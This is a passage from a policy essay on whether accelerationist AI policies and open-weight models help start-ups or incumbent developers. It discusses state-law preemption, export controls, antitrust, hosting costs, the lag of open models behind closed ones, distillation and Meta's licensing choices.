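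None of this requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model, and Trump's June order also ruled out licences. Accelerationists have a strong case against them. A start-up with enough cash for 18 months loses a third of its time to find customers if it waits six months for a licence, while Google has the money to wait. A licence also lets an official reject an idea before anyone has tried it, much as New York's examiners wanted the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon to prove he could do pincurls.

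However, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed, officials can stop a model without a licensing law. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify it. The Act would also bar federal officials from restricting a model on those grounds in any other way. For a newcomer with little influence in Washington, this might be safer than having no statute, although the Fable 5 letter relied on different grounds, which the bill might not affect.

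### Overriding state laws

Accelerationists also want Congress to stop states from writing their own AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Amazon, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). CCIA president Matt Schruers argued that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and may make some services leave a state (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A start-up would face the fixed cost of compliance in each state, so if each state's rules cost $100,000 to follow, one that sells in 20 states would pay $2 million.

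But who benefits depends on which laws Congress overrides. The June draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this could override several laws on developers, including three on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office says it targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

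The bill would remove state laws that mainly affect the leading companies and keep many that affect small firms. Companies like OpenAI and Google would get most of the relief, at least in California, where the "large" category starts at $500 million in revenue. A start-up that sells hiring software would still face 50 sets of rules on how employers may use it.

Overriding rules on AI use would do more for small firms. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Small businesses may well benefit from the change, even though xAI is a large company.

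The Trump administration has also opposed rules designed to spare small firms. A Utah bill, HB 286, put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill then died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Protecting start-ups can't be the whole reason for that opposition.

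CCIA's main estimate, by its chief economist, is that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because businesses would adopt AI faster and pay more tax. The figure depends on his own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if he is right, faster adoption could benefit the leading firms as easily as their challengers, so the estimate doesn't show which group the policy would help.

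A dynamist has reasons both to favor and to oppose leaving AI rules to the states. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and Postrel does want specific rules to compete with one another. But a student picks just one of her competing universities, whereas a Texas developer that sells nationwide has to obey California's law as well as Texas's. The strictest large state may end up setting the rule for everyone, which would leave little experiment to learn from.

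Congress has so far been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on them from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge such laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In November 2026, after Democrats won both houses, Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that more protective state laws would survive. Fiefia and many consumer advocates would welcome that, but a start-up that wants a single national rule wouldn't get one.

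### Faster permits for data centres and power

The July 2025 order on data centres helped large developers more than small ones, at least directly, because few newcomers can commit the $500 million that qualified a project for faster approval.

The indirect effect may be better for newcomers. Start-ups rent chips, and more data centres should lower the rent. How much they gain depends on who takes the new capacity. Suppose the leading developers use 40 of 100 units of computing power, and faster permits add another 20. If the leaders take 8 of the new units, their share stays at 40%. If they take 16, it rises to 56 out of 120, or about 47%. Outsiders still gain four units, but the leaders pull further ahead. Large developers can sign contracts for a data centre years before it opens, as Anthropic did for much of its capacity, so the second outcome seems more likely while demand is growing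 this fast.

A government that wanted to help outsiders could give them computing time. The June draft would have written the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource into law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The programme dates from the Biden administration and provides computing power, data and training to outside researchers. The draft also included grants for people who maintain widely used open-source software. These measures would speed up AI far less than a new power station would, but they would more clearly help challengers.

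### Export controls on chips

Accelerationists disagree about whether America should sell its best chips to China. Andreessen's fear of Chinese dominance is a reason against selling them, but Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese customers.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments to China.

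If each of those chips matched an H100, together they would have provided more computing power than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, enough to equip another frontier developer. Controls therefore protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from some of their most persistent challengers. The controls may also help American start-ups, because chips that don't go to China are available to other customers. And they may create a challenger to Nvidia, since Chinese developers who can't buy its chips have more reason to buy Huawei's.

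Whether accelerationist policy helps challengers or incumbents depends on whether Chinese developers count as challengers. Postrel's theory gives no reason to exclude them, because people can learn from a good idea wherever it comes from. The case for export controls rests mostly on military danger, which a test of competition can't measure. A dynamist might accept some loss of competition for that reason, but she should still count that loss when judging the policy.

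Commerce's discretion is another problem. It decided which Chinese companies could buy chips, and two of those it approved are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. On 16 November 2026, Commerce also moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties want to go further. Under the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely. A fixed rule would be harder to lobby around than case-by-case approval, but it would also restrict Chinese access more.

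### Lenient or strict antitrust

Andreessen and Horowitz complain, with some merit, that regulators stop big companies from buying start-ups. Suppose a start-up has a 10% chance of becoming an independent company worth $5 billion and a 30% chance of selling to a large firm for $500 million. Its expected value is $500 million + $150 million = $650 million. If the law rules out large buyers and a smaller one would pay only $100 million, the expected value falls to $530 million. Some investors would then put their money elsewhere, and fewer people would get to try their ideas.

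However, the large firm may be buying the company that would have displaced it. It can achieve much the same result without a formal takeover, as when Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in 2024 and paid to license its models. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is more ambiguous, because it ended Cursor's independence but gave SpaceX, which had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, a better chance of competing with them. A sensible merger policy would probably let start-ups sell themselves to weaker competitors while closely reviewing sales to the leaders.

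Antitrust can also open developers' routes to customers. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had become a new source of competition, but he barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and its Gemini app. Postrel could cite the chatbots as competition that arose without the court's help, and Frey could cite the ban on exclusive contracts as a way antitrust helps competitors. OpenAI, an incumbent in AI but a challenger in search, is among the companies most likely to benefit from the order.

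### AI Now and the barriers that markets create

The AI Now Institute thinks accelerationists misidentify the barriers facing challengers. It argues that Google, Microsoft and Meta can outspend competitors or buy them, and that they control how AI reaches paying customers. Google, for example, automatically added AI features to its customers' office software and then raised the price. Lighter regulation wouldn't let a start-up with a better writing assistant do the same.

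According to AI Now, the companies have also persuaded governments to see regulation as a barrier to innovation and to overlook how it can help competition. They use rivalry with China to get public support and avoid scrutiny. Government contracts and subsidies reduce the risk of their investments, so taxpayers may bear some of the loss if demand is lower than expected.

The timing supports AI Now's diagnosis. Five firms already dominated frontier training before California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, and until then the United States had hardly any regulation specific to frontier AI. Regulation therefore can't have been the main cause of the concentration. It could still increase the concentration, and AI Now doesn't measure by how much. Firms that control distribution also don't always win. Cursor, for example, took customers from GitHub Copilot.

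a16z told the Trump administration that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from start-ups and none from Big Tech incumbents. That was an exaggeration even for language models, and it works best if OpenAI and Anthropic still count as start-ups. Both have depended heavily on the large cloud companies, and neither is in the position of a newcomer with $10 million in revenue. Calling everyone outside the old giants "Little Tech" hides the difference between the companies that face the barrier and those that have become part of it.

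The costs also support AI Now's position. A $10 million compliance bill is small beside a frontier model that costs billions, and training costs are rising fast. Acceleration may push them up faster. In the earlier example, where costs grow 2.5-fold each year, a leading run costs $15.6 billion after three years. If a faster race made costs triple each year, the run would cost $27 billion, and an exemption from compliance costs could not offset the increase. Faster progress might help newcomers if it came from better methods they could copy, since matching older models would also get cheaper, but it would help them much less if it came from buying ever more chips.

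A dynamist would find it harder to accept AI Now's proposal that policymakers and activists reject the industry's pursuit of large-scale AI altogether. Someone would have to decide which kinds of AI should replace it, and Postrel would probably call that technocracy. But one can agree with AI Now about the problem and prefer a milder remedy, such as public computing time or stricter limits on mergers.

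No study seems to have isolated the effect of any of these policies on competition in AI, so the table gives reasoned guesses.

| Measure | Likely to gain most | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No licensing | newcomers | cost of delay |
| Override of state frontier laws | leading developers | whom the laws bind |
| Override of state laws on AI use | small firms | fixed costs; GDPR study |
| Faster permits | leading developers, then renters | who can book capacity |
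| Chip export controls | American developers over Chinese ones | scarcity of chips |
| Lenient merger policy | investors and buyers; founders in part | theory, with mixed cases |
| Strict antitrust | challengers, including large ones | history, with disputed causes |
| Public computing time | researchers and small firms | who receives it |

### Who pays for which measures

Some of the biggest technology companies belong to CCIA, a group that fights state AI rules on the same side as a16z. CCIA opposed Connecticut's broad AI law in March 2026 and asked the governor in May to veto it, but he signed it. These alliances are more mixed than the simplest version of the bootleggers and Baptists story predicts, in which the largest companies campaign for regulation and start-up investors campaign against it.

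Andreessen and Horowitz have also worked directly with Microsoft. They signed a16z's *AI for Startups* with the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. The document argues for an even playing field and praises open-source models for reducing imbalances of power between "major institutions and scrappy upstarts".

Political spending follows similar lines. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* reported in 2024 that a16z had put nearly $50 million into political action committees, most of it into one that supports the cryptocurrency industry. In August 2025 a new committee, Leading the Future, announced more than $100 million for campaigns against what it called a patchwork of state AI laws. Its main backers included a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored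 New York's frontier AI law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

a16z owns shares in many small companies but has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it can profit whether challengers or incumbents win. Anthropic might gain from rules that it already follows and a newcomer doesn't. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, because a fixed cost burdens a small firm more no matter who points it out. The donations show that the leading laboratories disagree about regulation. If rules reliably protected incumbents, Brockman and Anthropic would have less reason to fund opposite sides.

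## What do open weights decentralise, and what do they leave concentrated?

Open weights let many people use and alter finished models, so a start-up can build on a very good model without waiting for Congress. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, any company with enough hardware could download the model and use it in its own business. Open weights do much less to spread the training of new models, which still takes data, methods and computing power that few organisations have.

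### What a holder of weights can do

Someone who holds a model's weights can do five things that an API customer can't.

1. She can run the model privately. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from the maker of the Firefox browser, describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal. The model sits on the phone. Postrel's first rule asks that people be able to act on their own knowledge, and these farmers can do so without sending it to anyone.
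2. She can alter the model. A law firm in Nairobi could train it further on Kenyan contracts. The model then works like one of Postrel's generic units, which people combine for purposes that the maker never considered.
3. She can inspect it. A researcher can watch the model's internal calculations, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later, and publish what she finds wrong. Dynamists value this because it allows criticism that the developer doesn't control.
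4. She can keep it, even if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. Few suppliers can make a more lasting commitment.
5. She can choose who runs it. A user without suitable hardware can pay one of several hosting companies and leave if the service is bad, so the hosts have to compete.

Altering a model costs far less than training one. A cheap method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, as Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, explain. Suppose one layer of a model contains a grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin grids, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096):

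W′ = W + BA

Together *B* and *A* hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, so the user trains less than 1% as many numbers as the layer contains. A graduate student can often afford this, though never a frontier training run. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune a model through an API, but the altered model stays on the developer's computers, and customers lose access if the developer withdraws it.

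People use this freedom a great deal. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts more than two million models on Hugging Face. But about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads. A dynamist expects some models to be far more popular than others, and users are free to choose others. Still, a mistake in one of those 200 can spread to thousands of adapted versions.

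The freedom to inspect is also limited. The weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can tell from them which documents the model learned from or why its developer made the choices it did.

### What stays with the developer

The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI requires information about the training data as well as the code and weights (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). In August 2026, Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases against the Initiative's standards and found that none came with the data recipe. The missing recipes are no less of a problem because Mozilla chose the 16 itself, or because the ten criteria it prints beside the result come from the older definition for software, which doesn't mention training data. A Swiss public consortium has shown that a fuller release is possible by training a national model on public supercomputers and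 publishing the weights, data and training code.

Without the training recipe, a newcomer can build on a model but can't repeat its training with one change to see whether the result improves. The Open Source Initiative complains that the original developer's decisions become the defaults for all later users. Adapting Kimi K3 in a thousand ways tests what K3 is good for, but it hardly tests how to build AI. If K3's training left it with some deep limitation, all thousand versions may share it.

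David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), they complained that companies use the word "open" in confusing ways, often as marketing. Their 2024 article in Nature, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, goes through what AI requires: models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They accept that outsiders can scrutinise, reuse and extend the most open systems. But a start-up that adapts an open model still needs chips from a company like Nvidia and usually rents them from a company like Amazon. It may also write its code with PyTorch, a free framework that Meta created. If the start-up publishes an improvement, the large firms can use it too. Widder, Whittaker and West also argue that talk of openness can help large firms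 resist regulation.

The Nature article is clearly right about chips and cloud computing, because open weights create no new suppliers of either. Its argument about PyTorch is weaker, because anyone may copy and change the framework, and Meta handed control of it to a foundation in 2022. The article also appeared before Chinese developers became so important. On 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and open models held the next four. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the giants the article was about, and publishing weights helped them reach customers who might never have sent data to a company in China.

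Developers may also keep some control through the licence. Moonshot AI lets anyone use and alter Kimi K3 internally for free. But a company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The blog Interconnected points out that almost every cloud platform exceeds this threshold and that Moonshot will probably ask for a share of the revenue. Moonshot therefore has a say in who competes to host its model. These agreements also make it easier for the American government to restrict hosting, because it has clearer powers to block a business deal with a Chinese company than to ban a download.

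### How much hardware a user needs

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. The memory a model needs is roughly the number of weights times the bits that store each one, divided by the eight bits in a byte. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format:

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes twelve chips rather than ten, partly because the format stores a scaling factor with each small block of weights. The model also needs working memory for each conversation. Companies usually buy these chips in servers of eight, so a user would need two servers, or one with newer chips that have more memory.

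K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights, less than 4%, to produce each token. It divides most of its weights into 896 groups called experts and picks 16 for each token. This design saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may use different experts.

A user also needs enough work to justify such expensive machines. Suppose a company rents 16 H200s at $3 an hour each, or $1,152 a day. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which averages $6 per million if the company sends three tokens for every one it receives. Running K3 privately would then save money only above 192 million tokens a day, even before counting the cost of engineers to maintain it. A hospital might pay the difference to keep its patients' records private, but most small firms would be better off with a host.

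Smaller models are much easier to run. A model with 30 billion weights takes about 15 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so it fits on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer card match frontier performance within a year or less. A lag of a year can still mean a large gap in capability. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best model for a single graphics chip 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single server 10 points below.

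### How far behind open models are

Even the largest open-weight models trail the closed frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The delay averaged four months, up from about three months in its previous study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

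"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its test results to see how much the scores might vary, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples. If Epoch AI had required the open model's actual score to be higher, the delay would have been six months. Epoch AI also says the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

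The delay varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open models were six to seven months behind in computer security. On a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, they were about seven months behind.

An essay on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, but that private tests may exaggerate it. Testers who don't want to reveal their questions to a Chinese developer often have another company run the model, and a careless host can make the model look worse than it is. The newsletter Interconnects also objects that the standard comparisons give every model the same simple tools, although developers train their models to work with more elaborate ones.

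A delay in months doesn't tell a user which tasks an open model can't do yet. Mozilla therefore converts it into task length, using data from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Suppose this horizon doubles every *d* months for closed models and open models follow *L* months behind. Closed models can then always handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. Mozilla estimates *L* at 4.4 and *d* at 5.5:

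2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, the best open model has one of about 7 hours. If progress speeds up and the delay between them stays the same, the gap in horizons gets larger.

| Doubling time | Closed horizon ÷ open horizon | Open horizon when closed is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.74 | 6.9 hours |
| 4 months | 2.14 | 5.6 hours |
| 3 months | 2.76 | 4.3 hours |
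| 2 months | 4.59 | 2.6 hours |

Faster progress at the frontier leaves users of open models further behind in what they can do, unless open developers shorten the delay in matching frontier models. This is a difficulty for accelerationists who rely on open weights to keep AI decentralised.

Mozilla thinks open models may be catching up. It estimates that their horizon doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI, however, finds that the delay has grown slightly, and neither trend covers enough models to show which is right. Mozilla also overstates how sharp the cutoffs are when it claims that either kind of model can do a job under eight hours and neither can do one over twelve. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of its 12-hour tasks and succeeds at some longer ones.

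### Competition among hosts

When anyone with servers can offer the same model, hosts have to compete on price. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Open weights also give customers some protection from the developer. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. DeepSeek's customers could look for another host with the same weights, whereas customers of a closed model would have had to pay the higher price or change models.

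Choosing a host takes more than comparing prices, though. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same test questions to competing hosts of six open models and repeated the tests twice over 43 days. Some hosts charged up to 8.8 times as much as others for the same model. The cheapest host that was reliable and nearly as accurate as the best one typically charged half as much as the most expensive. More expensive hosts tended to be faster, but price had almost no relation to accuracy. On one set of maths questions, the same Llama model got between 40% and 75% right, depending on the host. One host's copy did nearly as well as others on general knowledge but much worse on problems that took several steps.

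Hosts can differ so much because they compress the weights differently and use different software. These differences weaken the dynamist case a little, since competition works better when customers can tell a bad product from a good one. A start-up may blame the model for a bad host's mistakes, but unlike a customer with only one supplier, it can test several hosts.

The six models in the study were mostly small or fairly old. Kimi K3 began with much less price competition. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven companies offering the model, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The licence and the cost of hardware may partly explain this.

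### How much people use open models

Much of the evidence on use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models and hosts. Nagle and Yue studied its traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models received about 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue, even though they cost about six times as much on average. Open models usually matched the closed leaders on standard tests within three to six months. Nagle and Yue estimate that if customers had switched whenever an open model was cheaper and better, they would have saved about $24.8 billion worldwide in 2025.

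This estimate depends heavily on what "better" means. It counts prices and test scores but leaves out reliability, legal protection, trust in the supplier and the effort of switching, as Nagle and Yue acknowledge. It also extrapolates from about 1% of the market. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, because the service is designed to make switching easy. Open models' share of the rest of the market in 2025 was therefore probably below 20%.

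Open models have gained ground on OpenRouter since. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models by tokens had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Open models' share of all AI use is less certain. When Mozilla announced its first report, it said they handle roughly a third, while the Open Source Initiative cites the same report for a figure of 20%. Both put open models' share of revenue at 4%. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of how many people use a model. Business Standard (2026) notes that open models do a lot of work for coding assistants and autonomous agents, which can use enormous numbers of tokens on a single task, so a few programmers may account for more tokens than thousands of chatbot users.

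Low prices alone don't seem to win many customers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower were used only about 0.5–0.7% more. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model gets cheaper. Better models usually cost more, so the comparison probably makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

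Developers who like open models also have trouble putting them into finished products. In May 2026, the market research firm SlashData worked with Mozilla to survey 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, and reported the results in *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. The survey found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those who used open models had them in a product that customers use, compared with 63% of those who used closed ones.

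SlashData blames the difference on missing tools for running and updating the models. It argues that if money or expertise were the problem, large companies would do much better than small ones. In its data from 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models was 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models was 53% and 57%, respectively.

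The explanation is plausible, but Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and so has a reason to prefer the view that open models lack tools to the view that they aren't good enough. Poor performance was among the difficulties developers reported least often, at 17%. But the most common, at 27%, was the high cost of infrastructure or computing, which counts against the claim that money isn't the problem. Large companies may also prefer a closed supplier because it offers ready-made security certificates and someone to call when the system fails.

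For a dynamist, the survey is still fairly good news. Most of these developers had tried open models, and half used them alongside closed ones, so they had an alternative if a closed supplier changed its terms. Such an alternative can restrain a supplier even when few customers use it.

### Do open models depend on the closed frontier?

The four-month delay could have two causes. Open developers may find their own methods or copy published ones, in which case they could carry on without OpenAI and Anthropic. They may instead rely on distillation, which would mean that open weights spread abilities the closed laboratories have to create first.

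A developer can train a new model on a closed model's answers, and can also use the closed model to grade the new model's attempts. Distillation usually happens late in training, after the new model has learned language and facts from an enormous amount of text.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it said had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek the same month, and in July Kratsios made his accusation against Moonshot from the White House.

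DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge, about its R1 reasoning model. When Nature published its paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek told the reviewers that it had not trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI, but conceded that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which may have contained text written by OpenAI's models. This answer doesn't cover what Anthropic says happened later. Moonshot credits K3's efficiency to a new design, which it says gets about 2.5 times as much out of training as K2's did. Even if so, Moonshot could also have used distillation.

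Outsiders have to take much of Anthropic's accusation on trust, because only Anthropic can see its customers' account records, and it competes with the companies it accused. If its numbers are right, and each of the 3.4 million exchanges it attributes to Moonshot contained 2,000 tokens, the exchanges totalled 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.04% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained K2. Claude's answers could therefore have supplied only a tiny part of what a model like K2 learned.

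In January 2025 DeepSeek published several small models that it had made by training other companies' open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own model, R1. The small models became far better at mathematics. DeepSeek had every right to use R1 this way, and the experiment shows that 3.4 million exchanges could be plenty to teach a particular skill.

Kimi K3's timing suggests that copying can't be the whole explanation. When K3 first appeared on 16 July, Claude Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about 18 days, because of the government's suspension. Yet the two models scored close together in Moonshot's tests, with K3 ahead on some tasks. The tests are imperfect evidence, since Moonshot admits that an older Claude model replaced Fable 5 on 35% of the tasks in one long programming test that K3 won. Moonshot may also have learned from earlier Claude models,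 or trained on Fable 5's answers at the last minute. Still, a company that could only copy would have struggled to get so close so quickly.

Ideas also move between open developers without help from closed ones. K3 uses a version of a memory-saving technique called multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek published in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are free to use it too, though outsiders can't tell whether they do.

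Distillation probably shortens the delay, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. A dynamist has no general objection to copying, and Postrel admired Toyota for improving on what it learned from Volkswagen. The closed laboratories can make distillation harder by banning accounts or hiding their models' reasoning. The Manhattan Institute reports that these laboratories have also asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against distillation. If they succeed in curbing it, and open models still arrive about four months after closed ones, distillation can't have mattered very much.

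## Who will keep funding and releasing open models?

Nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded, but a model soon goes out of date. If every developer had stopped publishing weights in 2024, users of open models would still have Llama 3, while customers of OpenAI and Anthropic would have moved on to far better models. Open weights therefore keep experimentation decentralised only as long as someone pays to train new models and releases their weights. Most of those who do this are companies, which can change their plans.

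### Why companies give models away

A company that has trained a model for its own products spends little more by publishing it. It does give up some of its secrets and the money that customers might have paid for access. Companies that make their money from something other than selling access to models therefore lose the least by publishing them.

A company that releases an open model may profit if it also sells a complement to AI models. Two products are complements when people use them together, so a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Suppose 1,000 firms would each pay up to $1 million a year to automate their customer service, and a closed developer takes $400,000 from each as profit. That leaves at most $600,000 per firm for chips, electricity and hosting. If an equally good model is free, each firm can spend the full $1 million on them, which makes another $400 million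 a year available to companies that sell computing. A chip company that captured a quarter of it would recover a $100 million training bill in a year.

Nvidia sells AI chips and publishes a family of open models called Nemotron. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the company's letter in defence of open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Amazon and Microsoft earn money by hosting whichever model a customer prefers. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and cheap AI helps businesses make more adverts.

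However, a chip or cloud company gains just as much when somebody else publishes the model. Once Moonshot releases Kimi K3, Amazon can rent out servers to run it without training anything. Each company that sells computing therefore has a reason to let another one pay for training, and if they all wait, there may be no new model.

A company may also publish weights to win developers who wouldn't yet trust it with their data. Some of them may later pay the company for hosting, and others will write useful software for the model. This works best for a little-known company. Once it becomes well known, the free copies compete with its own API. Alibaba has dealt with this by publishing many of its Qwen models while keeping some of the largest closed.

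Releasing an open model can also weaken a leader. If OpenAI charges $15 for work that an open model does nearly as well for $3, it has to cut its price or lose customers, and either way it has less money for its next training run. A developer in fourth place gives up little by releasing its model, because few customers were paying it, but it would have much more to lose if it reached first place.

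Governments and their allies have a national interest in supporting open models. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* argues that whoever supplies open models can influence the technology's direction and the norms that come with it. It says Alibaba's Qwen became the world's most widely adopted family of open models in January 2026, with more than 700 million downloads on Hugging Face. Support based on national interest may outlast any one company's business plan, but only while openness seems to serve that interest.

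### Meta's changes of course

Meta was for several years the most important Western source of open weights. It published Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 the next year. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta didn't sell access to models, so giving Llama away cost it no revenue. He also didn't want Meta to depend on another company's closed model the way its apps depended on Apple's phones.

Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Zuckerberg then spent heavily on a new laboratory. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. Meta published a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August. On 15 October it released a much larger one, described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion weights and can run on a pair of expensive desktop computers. It is a later version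 of Muse Spark than the one released in April, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Zuckerberg has argued against concentrating advanced AI among a few companies. That belief can't explain the timing of the release, because it was an equally good reason for openness in April and October. An editorial in The Indian Express treats the release as an attempt to regain ground from Chinese developers. It adds that Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 scored higher than Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents.

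Meta's competitive position seems to explain the timing of its decisions better than principle does. Meta kept Muse Spark closed when the model was fairly close to the American frontier, and opened a later version after competitors had moved further ahead. This is only an inference from one company's behaviour, but if it is right, the best American open model may usually come from a company that is struggling to sell its closed models.

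Meta's new licence suggests that the company also hopes to make money from companies that host its model. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model. Moonshot uses the same figure for Kimi K3. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences were much looser for hosts, since they required a separate agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Financial Express also notes that DeepSeek's licences have no such threshold.

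A company that only wanted AI models to be cheap would have no reason to restrict hosts. Meta now also offers its models through its own API, which weakens Zuckerberg's argument that openness costs it nothing. The restriction may still make future releases more likely, because a model that brings in some money is easier to keep funding. The drawback for users would be weaker price competition among hosts.

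Meta's changes left people who had built on Llama waiting 16 months after Llama 4 for another general-purpose release of any size from Meta. A start-up in that position can move to Qwen, but a LoRA correction trained for Llama's weights won't work on Qwen's, so the start-up has to repeat the training and test its product again.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

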